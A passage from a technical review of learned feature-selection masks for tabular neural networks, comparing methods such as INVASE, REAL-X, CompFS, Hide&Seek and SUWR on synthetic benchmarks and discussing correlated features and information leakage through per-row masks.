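The table compares results for Syn2 and Syn4 from Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), which are averages over five runs, with those from Ellinson and colleagues (2026), which are medians over 20 runs. Each result is TPR/FDR, in per cent. REAL-X first trains its predictor on rows with random features removed and then trains the selector.

| Method | Syn2, 2024 | Syn2, 2026 | Syn4, 2024 | Syn4, 2026 |
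|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 45 / 55 | 75 / 25 | 79 / 35 | 44 / 65 |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 10 | 90 / 4 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 20 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 42 | 98 / 15 |
| TabNet | 99 / 6 | not tested | 92 / 30 | not tested |
| Hide&Seek | not tested | 100 / 0 | not tested | 99 / 4 |

INVASE has similar results in both years, but the FDR of REAL-X on Syn2 is five times as high in 2024 as in 2026, and L2X improves on one function and gets worse on the other. A published score evidently reflects the implementation and its settings as much as the method. Medians can also hide failures. If nine of 20 runs went badly and the rest were perfect, the median would still be perfect.

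Part of L2X's error on Syn4 came from selecting the same number of features for every row. The user sets this number, and Ellinson and colleagues chose five. Only three features matter when X₁₁ is negative, so even a perfect ranking would have had an FDR of 40% on half the rows. They acknowledge this and also report results for three and four features. INVASE, which does not need this number to be set, lost true positives on Syn4 to Syn6 mainly because it often left out the switch feature.

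Selecting two of the 11 features at random on Syn1 gives an expected TPR of 18% and an FDR of 82%. LIME, which explains each prediction with a linear model fitted around that row, did barely better than chance, with 19% and 81%. A random forest gives only one feature ranking for the whole table, yet it ranked the features of Syn1 to Syn3 perfectly when given the number to select, so those three functions don't require per-row masks. On Syn4 to Syn6, the forest's TPR fell to between 60% and 67%, while Hide&Seek's stayed at 97% or above.

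TabNet did worst on Syn1, the simplest interaction, where only two features matter. Of the features it selected, 58% were irrelevant, so if it kept both relevant features, it also kept almost three irrelevant ones. Such extra features hardly worsen its predictions. On Syn4, Oosterhuis and colleagues report an AUC of 0.789 for TabNet and 0.792 for INVASE, even though TabNet's FDR was nearly three times as high.

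### Learned, perfect and absent masks

*DNF-Net* (Abutbul, Elidan and colleagues, 2020) used the six functions to measure how much a learned mask helps prediction. DNF-Net is a network modelled on logical formulas, but for this test its mask was placed in front of an ordinary network with two hidden layers. All rows share the same mask. Each entry is 1 if the absolute value of a trainable number exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Training replaces the gradient of this threshold function with that of a smooth curve.

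They compared this mask with an oracle mask that keeps exactly the relevant features and with no mask at all. For each function, they increased the number of features from 11 to 300 by adding irrelevant ones. Without a mask, the network became less accurate as features were added. With the learned mask, it came close to the oracle on Syn1 to Syn3. On Syn4 to Syn6, it improved clearly but fell short of the oracle.

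The oracle and the network without a mask are good baselines because together they show how much a perfect mask could gain and how much of that gain the learned mask achieves. Like the learned mask, the oracle mask for Syn4 is the same for every row, and it keeps all seven features that matter in at least one row. The shortfall on Syn4 to Syn6 therefore can't come from the lack of per-row masks. Abutbul and colleagues attribute it to the table having two regions with different interactions.

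However, the test measures only accuracy, not which features the mask kept. In their Syn3, the sine term has a standard deviation of 7 and the X₉ term has a standard deviation of 1, so a mask could drop X₉ and still come close to the oracle. They also tried four strengths of the sparsity penalty for the learned mask and kept the one that did best on validation data, while the other two networks had a single setting each. Near-oracle accuracy shows that the mask removed most of the harmful columns, but the mask may still have dropped a weak relevant feature or kept a few harmless irrelevant ones.

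## Testing masks on statistically correlated inputs

Most tests with planted groups draw every feature independently, so no column can stand in for another. Real tables contain many correlated columns, such as a customer's bills from consecutive months. Correlation gives a network several ways to compute nearly the same output, only some of which use the planted features, even though the target formula is unchanged. A mask can therefore score badly even when the network predicts almost perfectly.

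### Two identical columns

Suppose a health table records height twice, in centimetres and in inches. After rescaling to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the two columns are identical, so write x for both. With mask weights m₁ and m₂ and next-layer weights w₁ and w₂, a hidden unit receives

w₁m₁x + w₂m₂x = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂)x.

The output depends only on the sum in brackets. A sum of 1 can come from the mask (1, 0) with w₁ = 1 or from the mask (0.5, 0.5) with w₁ = w₂ = 1. More data can't distinguish these masks, because the two columns are identical in every row.

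Weight decay can decide. If the mask weights add up to 1, the cheapest next-layer weights that do the job have

w₁² + w₂² = 1 / (m₁² + m₂²).

This penalty is 1 for a single copy, 1.92 for the mask (0.6, 0.4) and 2 for an even split. Making an uneven split more uneven always lowers the penalty, so training favours a single copy, and the random starting values determine which one. A mask that keeps height in centimetres and drops height in inches may describe its network correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that height in inches has no bearing on health.

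Batch normalisation weakens this preference, because with it a network such as a DANet can shrink both next-layer weights without changing the output. The penalty can then be negligible for any split, so choosing one copy barely reduces it. A DANet may well keep both copies, and its mask would then show a group whose members are merely redundant.

In theory, random gates like those in CompFS also favour a single copy. If each copy has a selection probability of 0.5, both gates are closed in a quarter of the training steps, and the network receives no height value. If one copy has a probability of 1 and the other 0, the average is the same, so the size penalty is too, but the network always receives height.

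### The lasso and the elastic net

Statisticians know this problem from the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute sizes of its coefficients. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) observes that the lasso tends to keep one feature from a highly correlated set and "does not care which one is selected". For two identical columns with a total effect of 1, the coefficients (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) all give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the lasso has no unique solution.

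Their elastic net adds a second penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients. This makes an even split cheaper, since 0.5² + 0.5² is only half of 1². The same kind of penalty thus spreads the effect in the elastic net and concentrates it behind a mask. The reason is that the elastic net squares the effect itself, while weight decay squares only the next-layer weight, which has to grow to make up for a small mask weight. The costs for a total effect of 1 are:

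| Penalty | One copy | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1 | 1 |
| Squared part of the elastic net | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared weights behind a mask that adds up to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Squares of both mask and weights, with no fixed total for the mask | 2 | 2 |

In the last case, the penalty for producing an effect β is smallest when the mask and the weight both have magnitude √|β|, which gives a penalty of 2|β|. The penalty then acts like the lasso's and does not determine how the effect is split between the inputs.

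Zou and Hastie also prove a result for columns that are similar but not identical. If two standardised features have correlation ρ and coefficients of the same sign, the coefficients differ by at most

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

measured relative to the summed absolute values of the target. Here λ₂ is the strength of the squared penalty, and the bound applies before a final rescaling of the coefficients. The square root is 1 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99, so strongly correlated features get similar coefficients and tend to enter or leave the model together.

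Zou and Hastie call this the grouping effect. They wanted it for gene data, where genes in the same biological pathway can be highly correlated and a researcher would like to see all of them. The elastic net is a linear model in which features don't interact, so these groups reflect only correlation.

### How similar is too similar

A real stand-in usually differs a little from the feature it stands in for, so enough data can reveal which of the two the target depends on. Suppose y = x₁ + noise, where x₁ and the noise have variance 1, and x₂ is a stand-in for x₁ with correlation r. In a linear regression on both features with n rows, the estimated coefficient of x₁ is about √(n(1 − r²)) standard errors from zero. Reaching two standard errors takes about 200 rows if r = 0.99, and about 2,000 if r = 0.999.

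Mild correlation is rarely a problem. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), which introduced STG, tested it on a linear target with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring features, 0.09 between features two places apart, and so on. STG needed fewer rows than the lasso to find the relevant features. However, a neighbour in this test explains only 9% of a feature's variance, so it is a poor substitute for that feature.

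### CompFS with features correlated in threes

CompFS task 4 is much harder. It has the same kind of target as task 2, but the features now come in strongly correlated trios: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and so on. The label is 1 if x₁x₄ > 0.30 or x₇x₁₀ > 0.30, so the planted groups are {1,4} and {7,10}, and each of these four features has two close substitutes. Imrie and colleagues report these averages for CompFS over ten runs:

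| Measure | Task 2, independent features | Task 4, correlated trios |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| FDR | 0% | 51.9% |
| Group similarity | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Number of groups | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 95.8% |

More than half of the selected features are now false discoveries, but the accuracy is the same, so someone who saw only the accuracy would have no reason to trust the masks less.

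Gradient-boosted trees found all four relevant features on the same task with no false discoveries and 98.5% accuracy, so the data did not cause the false discoveries. STG, which had handled the mild correlation well, kept all four relevant features but had an FDR of exactly 66.7% in every run, the rate that results from keeping all twelve members of the four relevant trios.

One likely cause is that the gates are random, so x₂ can fill in for x₁ while the gate for x₁ is still sometimes closed. Imrie and colleagues multiply the size penalty in CompFS by the square root of the number of columns, but adding a third feature to a pair still raises the penalty by only about 0.002. A good substitute might easily lower the prediction error by more than that, whereas an irrelevant feature doesn't.

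Substitutes also let groups duplicate information without incurring the overlap penalty, which compares groups column by column. For example, the groups {1,4,7,10} and {2,5,8,11} have no overlap, although they contain nearly the same information. CompFS also rewards this duplication by training each group to predict the target on its own. But a version of CompFS with a single group, and therefore no overlap penalty, still had an FDR of 63.1%, so duplication between groups can't fully explain the false discoveries.

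Imrie and colleagues conclude that CompFS can still uncover the group structure in task 4, but the average scores are not enough to confirm this. The groups {1,2,4,5} and {7,8,10,11}, which pair the features correctly and only add a substitute for each, would have an FDR of 50% and a group similarity of 0.50, close to the reported values. The groups {1,4,7,10} and {2,5,8,11} would have exactly the same scores, but they don't pair the features at all.

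Group similarity can also score a selection too low. Suppose a network selects {2,5} and {8,11}, replacing every true feature with a close substitute. Its TPR is 0%, its FDR is 100% and its group similarity is 0, the same as if it had selected four columns of pure noise. But if each substitute has a correlation of 0.99 with the original, the product x₂x₅ has a correlation of 0.98 with x₁x₄, so the network loses little accuracy.

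A simple remedy is to compute the score twice, first on the original features to check whether a method found the right columns, and then with every feature replaced by the name of its trio to check whether it found the right relations. On the second score, the groups of substitutes get 1 instead of 0. The two answers with an FDR of 50% are also no longer tied, because the one that pairs the features correctly gets 1 and the other gets 0.5.

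### Hide&Seek on correlated data

Ellinson and colleagues tested per-row masks on the six-function benchmark, giving every pair of features the same correlation ρ and raising it from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They averaged F1, the harmonic mean of the TPR and one minus the FDR, over the six functions. Hide&Seek, which fills dropped features with random draws from their columns, had the highest average F1 at every ρ.

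This test is milder than a correlation of 0.9 suggests, because no feature has a close substitute. The features all share one common component, but each also has a part of its own, so even at ρ = 0.9 the other ten features together explain only 89% of a feature's variance. Correlation also changes the task. In Syn1, the label depends on X₁X₂, and X₁ alone gives no information about it when the features are independent. At ρ = 0.9, the expected product given X₁ is 0.9X₁², so X₁ becomes informative by itself.

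Correlation can even make a method look better. LIME marked the switch feature X₁₁ as important in 18% of rows at ρ = 0 and in 94% at ρ = 0.8, probably because X₁₁ had become a proxy for the other relevant features rather than because LIME had become better at recognising switches. These figures come from one run per function, so small differences between them mean little.

A second experiment used real features with planted targets. Ellinson and colleagues took ten financial columns from a table of 30,000 credit-card customers, used age as the switch feature, and generated labels with the six benchmark functions. The table shows the median F1 over 20 runs, in per cent:

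| Function | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE does slightly better than Hide&Seek on Syn1 and far better on Syn2, where Hide&Seek missed a third of the relevant features and 26% of its selections were false. Syn2 may be so hard because of the columns it uses. If the features are numbered in the order the paper lists them, Syn2 depends on four consecutive monthly bills, and the bills from the months just before and after are irrelevant but close substitutes. Syn3 depends on one bill and three payments, which Hide&Seek recovered perfectly. Averaging over six functions, as the sweep does, would hide such a failure.

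On the three functions with a switch, Hide&Seek had the highest F1, but the methods' FDRs ranged from 28% to 41%, compared with 1% to 15% for the same methods on independent features. On correlated financial data, about a third of the features these masks select are therefore likely to be irrelevant.

Predictive performance is again a poor guide to mask quality. On Syn2, INVASE selected exactly the right features but had the lowest AUC of the three methods, 0.863, while Hide&Seek reached 0.885 with worse masks.

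In a smaller test on Californian housing data, longitude determined which of three formulas applied. Hide&Seek had the highest F1 score (88%, compared with 83% for both INVASE and REAL-X). But REAL-X had the lowest false discovery rate (10%, compared with 17% for the other two), so the best choice depends on whether missing a relevant feature or selecting an irrelevant one does more harm.

### Grouping redundant features on purpose

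One way to handle redundant features is to show them as groups. *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that sorts each row's features into k non-overlapping groups and selects the m most important. It represents each group by the sum of its features' values. One part of the network tries to reconstruct the whole row from these sums, and another predicts the label from the selected groups. If two features are near copies, their sum is enough to recover both, so training the network to reconstruct the row favors grouping them.

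The paper defines two kinds of redundancy. Write I(A; B | Z) for the information that A gives about B when Z is already known. With respect to some variables Z, a feature Xⱼ has:

- representation redundancy if I(Xⱼ; X | Z) = 0, so that Z already determines the feature.
- relevant redundancy if Xⱼ is informative about the label Y but I(Xⱼ; Y | Z) = 0, so that it adds nothing once Z is known.

These groups mean nearly the opposite of those in CompFS. In one of the paper's tests, the label depends on X₁X₃, X₂ is correlated with X₁, and X₄ is correlated with X₃. The network of Masoomi and colleagues should return {1,2} and {3,4}, while CompFS should return {1,3}. Both answers are right, but a reader has to know whether the network was built to group correlated features or features that jointly affect the label.

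The definition of relevant redundancy also works poorly for interactions. If X₁ and X₃ are independent and symmetric around zero, neither alone is informative about the sign of their product. An exact copy of X₁ would then fail the definition's first condition, even though it is fully redundant with X₁.

On nine synthetic datasets with 100,000 training rows each, the network recovered the correlated groups with at least 99% accuracy. But in the test with X₁X₃ and two correlated pairs, it still predicted 91% of labels correctly when it could use only one group per row, even though the label depends on both pairs. Either the network had put X₁ and X₃ in one group, or its choice of group leaked information about the label.

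### Correlated gates

Another response is to change how the gates open and close during training. Imrie and colleagues suggest correlated gates as a possible remedy for CompFS. *Self-Supervision Enhanced Feature Selection with Correlated Gates* (Lee, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) uses them in a network for data with few labels and strongly correlated features. The method draws all the gates together from a distribution that accounts for the correlations between features. It also pretrains the network on incomplete sets of features from unlabelled rows.

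*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) does something similar for per-row masks. Ordinary random gates use an independent random number for each feature. The copula method draws correlated numbers instead, which changes how often features are selected together but not each feature's own selection probability.

Sharing random numbers between gates can remove the benefit of keeping a substitute feature. Suppose x₁ is selected with probability 0.9 and its substitute x₂ with probability 0.6. With independent gates, x₂ is open in 60% of the steps in which x₁ is closed, so it often replaces x₁. If both gates use the same random number, x₂ is open only when x₁ is also open. It can then no longer replace x₁, and the size penalty should remove it unless it adds information of its own. If the two features are exact copies, the choice between them is still arbitrary.

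Some evidence suggests that correlated gates make selection more decisive. *Differentiable Feature Selection, a Reparameterization Approach* (2021) trained networks to reconstruct images of handwritten digits from about 30 pixels, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A method with independent gates spread low probabilities over the whole centre of the image, so it barely selected at all, while methods with correlated gates concentrated on fewer pixels. Training evidently doesn't always get independent gates to settle on one of several copies, though in theory they should. However, the task was reconstruction and the correct pixels are unknown, so the result doesn't show whether the more decisive methods chose correctly.

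### Clustering before training

The simplest way to handle correlated features is to group them before training. Mazrouei (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, computes the Spearman correlation between each pair of numerical columns, which measures how well their rankings agree. The method then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their columns, where distance is one minus the absolute correlation. During pretraining, the network has to fill in hidden values, and half the time Mazrouei hides a whole cluster so that the network can't copy a value from a closely correlated column. Removing this step had no reliable effect on predictions, but the comparison covered only four datasets, so a small benefit remains possible.

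Clustering can help interpretation more than accuracy. A user can train the masks on one representative from each cluster and report each result for the whole cluster. In CompFS task 4, the right conclusion would be that some feature in the first trio interacts with some feature in the second. This is less specific than naming x₁ and x₄, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice between near copies. The clusters also stay the same when the network is retrained, because they depend only on the data. The user still has to choose a distance cut-off, and a cluster can hide a real difference between its members.

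Clustering is also the baseline that a learned grouping has to beat. It uses neither a network nor the target, so it can't detect which features the target depends on jointly. If a network's groups match the clusters, the masks may reflect only the correlations. Masoomi and colleagues tested a baseline that clusters features by correlation and then selects whole clusters with a linear model. On images of all ten digits, it classified 85.0% correctly, compared with 91.6% for their own network. But a lasso without groups reached 86.0%, so the gap probably comes more from the use of a linear model than from the quality of the clusters.

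On task 4, the clustering baseline has a group similarity of 0.58, higher than the 0.47 of CompFS, but only because Imrie and colleagues gave it the four true features. These features come from different trios, so their correlations contain no information about the planted pairs, and any split of them into a group of three and a single feature would also score 0.58. A fairer baseline would cluster the features that CompFS selected into the same number of groups.

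The design of the synthetic data matters as much as the baseline. If the features within each planted group are also correlated with one another, clustering may recover the groups perfectly, so a high score for the masks is not evidence that they detect interactions. Task 4 avoids this problem by correlating each feature with irrelevant columns instead of with its partner. Clustering all 500 columns and keeping the four relevant trios would give a group similarity of only 0.125, so a network that scored well must have learned the pairs from the target.

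## Testing whether a per-row mask leaks hidden information

Per-row masks can mislead even when all columns are independent, because the selector can choose features based on values that the mask then hides. A predictor trained together with the selector can learn what each choice implies about those hidden values. Someone reading the mask sees only the selected features and will assume that the prediction came from their values.

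### A perfect prediction from too few features

Oosterhuis and colleagues show the problem with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target y = x₁ + x₂. Their selector shows at most one feature per row:

| x₁ | x₂ | What the predictor receives | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Although the masks hide five of the eight values in the table, the predictor can always be right because each of its four possible inputs occurs with only one value of y. But x₁ = 1 alone leaves y equally likely to be 1 or 2. The predictor can output 2 only because the selector never shows x₁ unless x₂ is 1. A reader would wrongly conclude from the mask that x₁ alone determines y.

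### The condition for no leakage

Let S be the set of selected features, x_S their values, and x_R the values of the remaining features. Oosterhuis and colleagues define two kinds of leakage:

- Label leakage: p(y | x_S, the selector chose S) differs from p(y | x_S).
- Feature leakage: p(x_R | x_S, the selector chose S) differs from p(x_R | x_S).

The example has both label leakage and feature leakage. Given x₁ = 1, the probability that y = 2 is 0.5, but it rises to 1 once we know the selector showed only x₁. The probability that x₂ = 1 rises in the same way. Feature leakage is a problem in itself because a mask is not supposed to reveal the values it hides. It also tends to cause label leakage, since features usually carry information about the label.

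They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values selected:

p(S | x, y) = p(S | x_S).

In other words, if two rows have the same values for the features in S, the selector must choose S with the same probability for both. The selector in the example breaks this rule because it chooses x₁ alone for the row (1,1) but not for (1,0), even though x₁ = 1 in both.

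A shared mask always meets the condition because it is the same for every row, so it can't reveal anything about a particular one. DANets and CompFS therefore don't leak in this sense. A per-row mask can meet the condition too. In the café example, a selector that picks the drinks according to the temperature leaks if it hides the temperature, but not if it always shows it.

One can test for a leak by keeping the values that the mask selected in a row, replacing the others with values that could occur alongside them, and running the selector again. If the probability of the original selection changes for even one row, the selector leaks. Finding no change in many rows doesn't prove that it never leaks. The test also doesn't measure how much the predictor benefits from a leak.

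### A digit from a single pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, first identified the problem in selectors and predictors trained together. They trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from one pixel per image, and it got 96.0% right. The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, so the selector had in effect classified the digit itself and passed the answer to the predictor through its choice of one of 784 pixel positions.

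The training objective rewards this. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per row. With d features, there are d + 1 different masks that select at most one feature. These are enough to signal every class, so selecting more features only adds to the sparsity penalty.

Their test for such codes, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on rows in which each feature is hidden at random with probability 0.5. Random masks contain no information about the row, so the evaluator can learn only what the visible values imply. One then gives it the selector's masks and compares its accuracy with that of the original predictor. On the digits, the results in per cent were:

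| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together, so REAL-X's better result can't be due to the optimisation method. Training a new predictor on the selector's masks would not have exposed the codes, because the new predictor could learn them too.

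A drop in AUC under EVAL-X can come from the evaluator as well as from leakage, because a single network has to handle every possible set of features. To measure the evaluator's effect, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets of the 11 benchmark features. On Syn4, INVASE had an AUC of 0.803 with its own predictor, 0.740 with EVAL-X and 0.767 with the separate networks. More than two fifths of the drop from 0.803 to 0.740 therefore came from EVAL-X predicting less well than the separate networks.

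### Scores that are impossible without leakage

A stricter test is to calculate the best score that any selector without leakage could reach, and then check whether a method beats it. Oosterhuis and colleagues did this with ten independent binary features and the target

y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)².

There are only 1,024 different rows, and every method was trained and tested on all of them. This is small enough for linear programming to find the lowest error possible without leakage for each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had lower errors than this, so all four must leak hidden information. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features.

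That is below the limit. A perfect prediction requires knowing all five products, so it needs at least one feature from each pair, or five in total. Without leakage, the average must be higher, because the selector has to show one feature of a pair before its choice can depend on either value. If that feature is 0, the product is 0, but if it is 1, the selector must show the other feature too. This takes an average of 1.5 features per pair, or 7.5 per row, while a shared mask needs all ten.

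A mask can encode the target in its choice of features while showing very few of them. The target has only six possible values, and there are 11 different masks that show at most one of ten features, so each value can have its own mask. TabNet can also pass information through the sizes of its mask weights.

The test shows what these designs allow when conditions favour leakage. It has no unseen rows, so a code that works on the training rows works on every row. On ordinary tables, a network may not find such a code, or may find one that works only on the training rows.

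### Missing switch features

On tabular data, leakage is most likely to affect switch features. Jethani and colleagues prove that if a switch decides between different sets of relevant features, the best solution omits the switch. In Syn4, for example, a mask that shows only X₁ and X₂ reveals that X₁₁ is negative. Omitting X₁₁ therefore doesn't hurt the prediction, and it reduces the penalty by one feature.

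Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If the value is abnormal, heart imaging should be used to judge the risk of death, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A leaking mask would show the imaging result but not the blood test that made it relevant.

Ellinson and colleagues describe a second way to hide a switch that works even if the switch is the only relevant feature. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If the network replaces hidden values with 0, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that 0 means warm. Ellinson and colleagues prove that this solution has a lower loss than the intended one, and that it can hide the switch in every row where its value falls in its most common range. For X₁₁, which is equally often positive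 and negative, this is half the rows.

In their test on Syn4 to Syn6, INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek had medians of 100%. The table compares these results with those of the two earlier papers and with the test on ten binary features:

| Method | Syn4, Jethani and colleagues | Syn4, Oosterhuis and colleagues | Syn4 to Syn6, Ellinson and colleagues | Beat the leak-free optimum |
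|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24% | 57% | about 58% | Yes |
| INVASE | 41% | 56% | about 51% | Yes |
| TabNet | not tested | 99.7% | not tested | Yes |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| SUWR | not tested | 100% | not tested | No |
| Hide&Seek | not tested | not tested | 100% | not tested |

The near-50% switch rates of INVASE and L2X support the theory less than they seem to. The proof shows only that a selector can hide the switch in half the rows, and other codes can hide it in every row. In single runs on slightly correlated features, INVASE selected the switch in only 6% of rows on average. Selecting five of the 11 features at random would include the switch 45% of the time. L2X's TPR on Syn4 was no higher, so its low switch rate may simply reflect poor selection.

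The evidence of leakage is stronger for INVASE. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch to every mask by hand, INVASE's TPR rose to at least 99.8% on all three functions. The feature it tended to miss was therefore the switch, which the predictor doesn't need if the mask leaks its value.

However, a method can select the switch and still leak hidden information. TabNet and REAL-X almost always select it, yet both beat the leak-free optimum on the ten binary features.

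### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Its predictor trains only on random masks, as in EVAL-X, so the selector can't influence it and the two can't develop a code. Ellinson and colleagues therefore list REAL-X as avoiding leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that it leaks.

The disagreement comes from their definitions, as the target y = x₁ + x₂ shows. Suppose REAL-X has an ideal predictor. With no features, its best guess is 1, which is right half the time. The selector receives the whole row, so it can hide both features when y is 1 and show both otherwise. Every prediction is then correct, with an average of one feature shown per row. Without leakage, the best possible accuracy for that average is 75%, because the predictor is right only half the time unless it receives both features, which can happen in at most half the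 rows.

The predictor makes the same prediction for an empty mask as it would if the features had been hidden at random, so it hasn't learned a code. But the selector leaves out the evidence whenever that default prediction is right, so an empty mask still reveals that y = 1. This is label leakage under the 2024 definition. The REAL-X objective even favours this solution if the penalty per feature is between about 0.35 and 0.69.

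Jethani and colleagues and Ellinson and colleagues ask whether the predictor exploits the pattern of hidden features, which REAL-X prevents. Oosterhuis and colleagues set a condition that also rules out selectors that use hidden values to decide how much to show. EVAL-X can't detect such selectors, because an ideal evaluator would make the same default guess as the REAL-X predictor and would also be right every time. The definition from Oosterhuis and colleagues is therefore better for a reader who wants to know whether the visible values justify the prediction.

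REAL-X also has a practical drawback, because its predictor must work with every subset of features. With 100 features, the chance that a random mask shows five or fewer is about 6 in 10²³, so the predictor practically never trains on masks as sparse as the ones it later receives. When Ellinson and colleagues extended Syn1 to 100 features, REAL-X had a median F1 of 48%, compared with 90% for Hide&Seek.

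Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, found a smaller drop in accuracy on images. REAL-X classified 90.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a network that received the full images. They suggest that a predictor trained on random masks can't adapt to the selector's structured masks.

The value that replaces hidden features also causes problems. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) point out that with a constant replacement value, the ideal predictor has sudden jumps that are hard for a neural network to learn. In theory, REAL-X needs a constant that never occurs in the data, so that the predictor can recognise hidden features. But in the paper's tests on Syn6, where the features have a standard deviation of 1, the masks became much worse when the constant was below −1 or above 1.

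### Selecting features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid leakage by never giving the selector a value that the final mask hides. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), builds each mask as follows:

1. It starts with an empty mask.
2. From the values selected so far, the selector computes the probability of stopping.
3. If the process continues, the selector uses the same values to choose one or more new features, which stay in the mask for good.
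4. The process repeats until it stops or reaches a maximum number of steps.

The selector never receives the hidden values, so they can't influence the result, and the leak-free condition holds however the networks are trained. On the ten binary features, SUWR came close to the leak-free optimum without beating it.

To avoid leakage, SUWR must choose the first feature before its selector has seen any values, so it uses the same probabilities for every row. Any leak-free selector that shows exactly one feature per row has the same limit if all combinations of feature values can occur. Suppose there are two independent features, x₁ and x₂. The probability of showing x₁ may depend only on x₁, and the probability of showing x₂ only on x₂. These probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination of values, so both must be constant and the mask can't adapt to the row.

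Choosing the first feature before seeing any of a row's values suits problems where the same feature is worth checking first in every row, such as the temperature in the café example or the switch feature, X₁₁, in the benchmark. SUWR selected X₁₁ in every row of Syn4 to Syn6. On Syn4 it found 98% of the relevant features, but 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It apparently seldom stopped before reaching that test's maximum of five features, since always selecting five would give about the same error rate when half the rows need only three.

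SUWR still predicted better than the methods with leakage. On unseen rows of Syn4, its AUC was 0.810, compared with 0.792 for INVASE and 0.818 for a network given exactly the relevant features. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage creates more ways to overfit, since a code in the mask can fit the training rows without working on new ones. That would explain why the methods with leakage did impossibly well on the ten binary features but worse than SUWR on Syn4.

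SUWR also rules out some masks that don't leak. Suppose three columns encode a category, so that exactly one of them is 1. A mask that shows only that column leaks nothing, because the 1 already implies that the others are 0. But SUWR may select a column containing a 0 first, and it can't remove that column later. Tables often encode categories this way, so SUWR may show more columns than necessary. It also has to run the selector once per step, which is slow if a mask needs many features. For images of clothing, Oosterhuis and colleagues reduced the number of steps by selecting pixels in patches of nine.

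### Replacing hidden values at random

Hide&Seek keeps joint training and relies on random replacement values to stop the predictor from recognising hidden features by a 0. Senetaire and colleagues had already proposed random replacement for the same purpose. In one of their tests, each image shows a handwritten digit next to an item of clothing, and only the digit determines the label, so selecting clothing pixels is a sign of leakage. The selector chose fewer clothing pixels when hidden pixels were replaced with random values than when they were replaced with a constant, whether or not the predictor had trained on random masks.

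Random replacement disrupts simple codes. Applying it to the selector in the first table of this section lowers the predictor's best accuracy from 100% to 50%, which it could also reach by always predicting 1.

It doesn't guarantee the leak-free condition, though. The selector in Hide&Seek is an ordinary network that receives the whole row, so hidden values can still influence the selection. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version where masks contain only zeros and ones and replacements are drawn from their distribution given the selected values. The altered rows would then have the same distribution as the originals, so the predictor couldn't distinguish them. But this argument treats the set of selected features as fixed. They acknowledge in an appendix that a similar guarantee for knockoffs (synthetic replacement columns) fails when the selection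 depends on the row.

A small example shows that the idealised version can leak. Suppose there are three independent binary features, and y is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. One or two of the features give no information about y, so without leakage the predictor needs all three to do better than chance. Now suppose the selector keeps one feature whose value equals y and replaces the other two with random values. Such a feature always exists: if y is 1, at least one feature is 1, and if y is 0, an even number of the three are 1, so at least one is 0. The predictor can then guess the majority of the three values, which equals y unless both random values differ from y, so it can be right 75% of the time.

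If the selector chooses at random whenever several features match y, the altered rows have exactly the same distribution as the original rows. But their relation to the labels changes, and a jointly trained predictor can learn the new relation.

Whether training favours such a code depends on the task and the penalty. With the penalty that Ellinson and colleagues used on the benchmark, showing all three features gives a loss of 0.30, while the code gives 0.58. With 11 features and the same rule for y, the selector could keep every feature that equals y, about half of them on average. The predictor could then be right about 97% of the time, and the loss would be about 0.25, lower than the 0.30 for showing everything. This target is artificial and hard for a network to learn, but the example shows that the design doesn't rule out leakage.

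The evidence from less artificial targets is better. Hide&Seek selected the switch in at least 99.4% of rows at every correlation Ellinson and colleagues tested, up to 0.9. But REAL-X and TabNet also do well on switches, so a comparison with the leak-free optimum on the ten binary features would be more informative.

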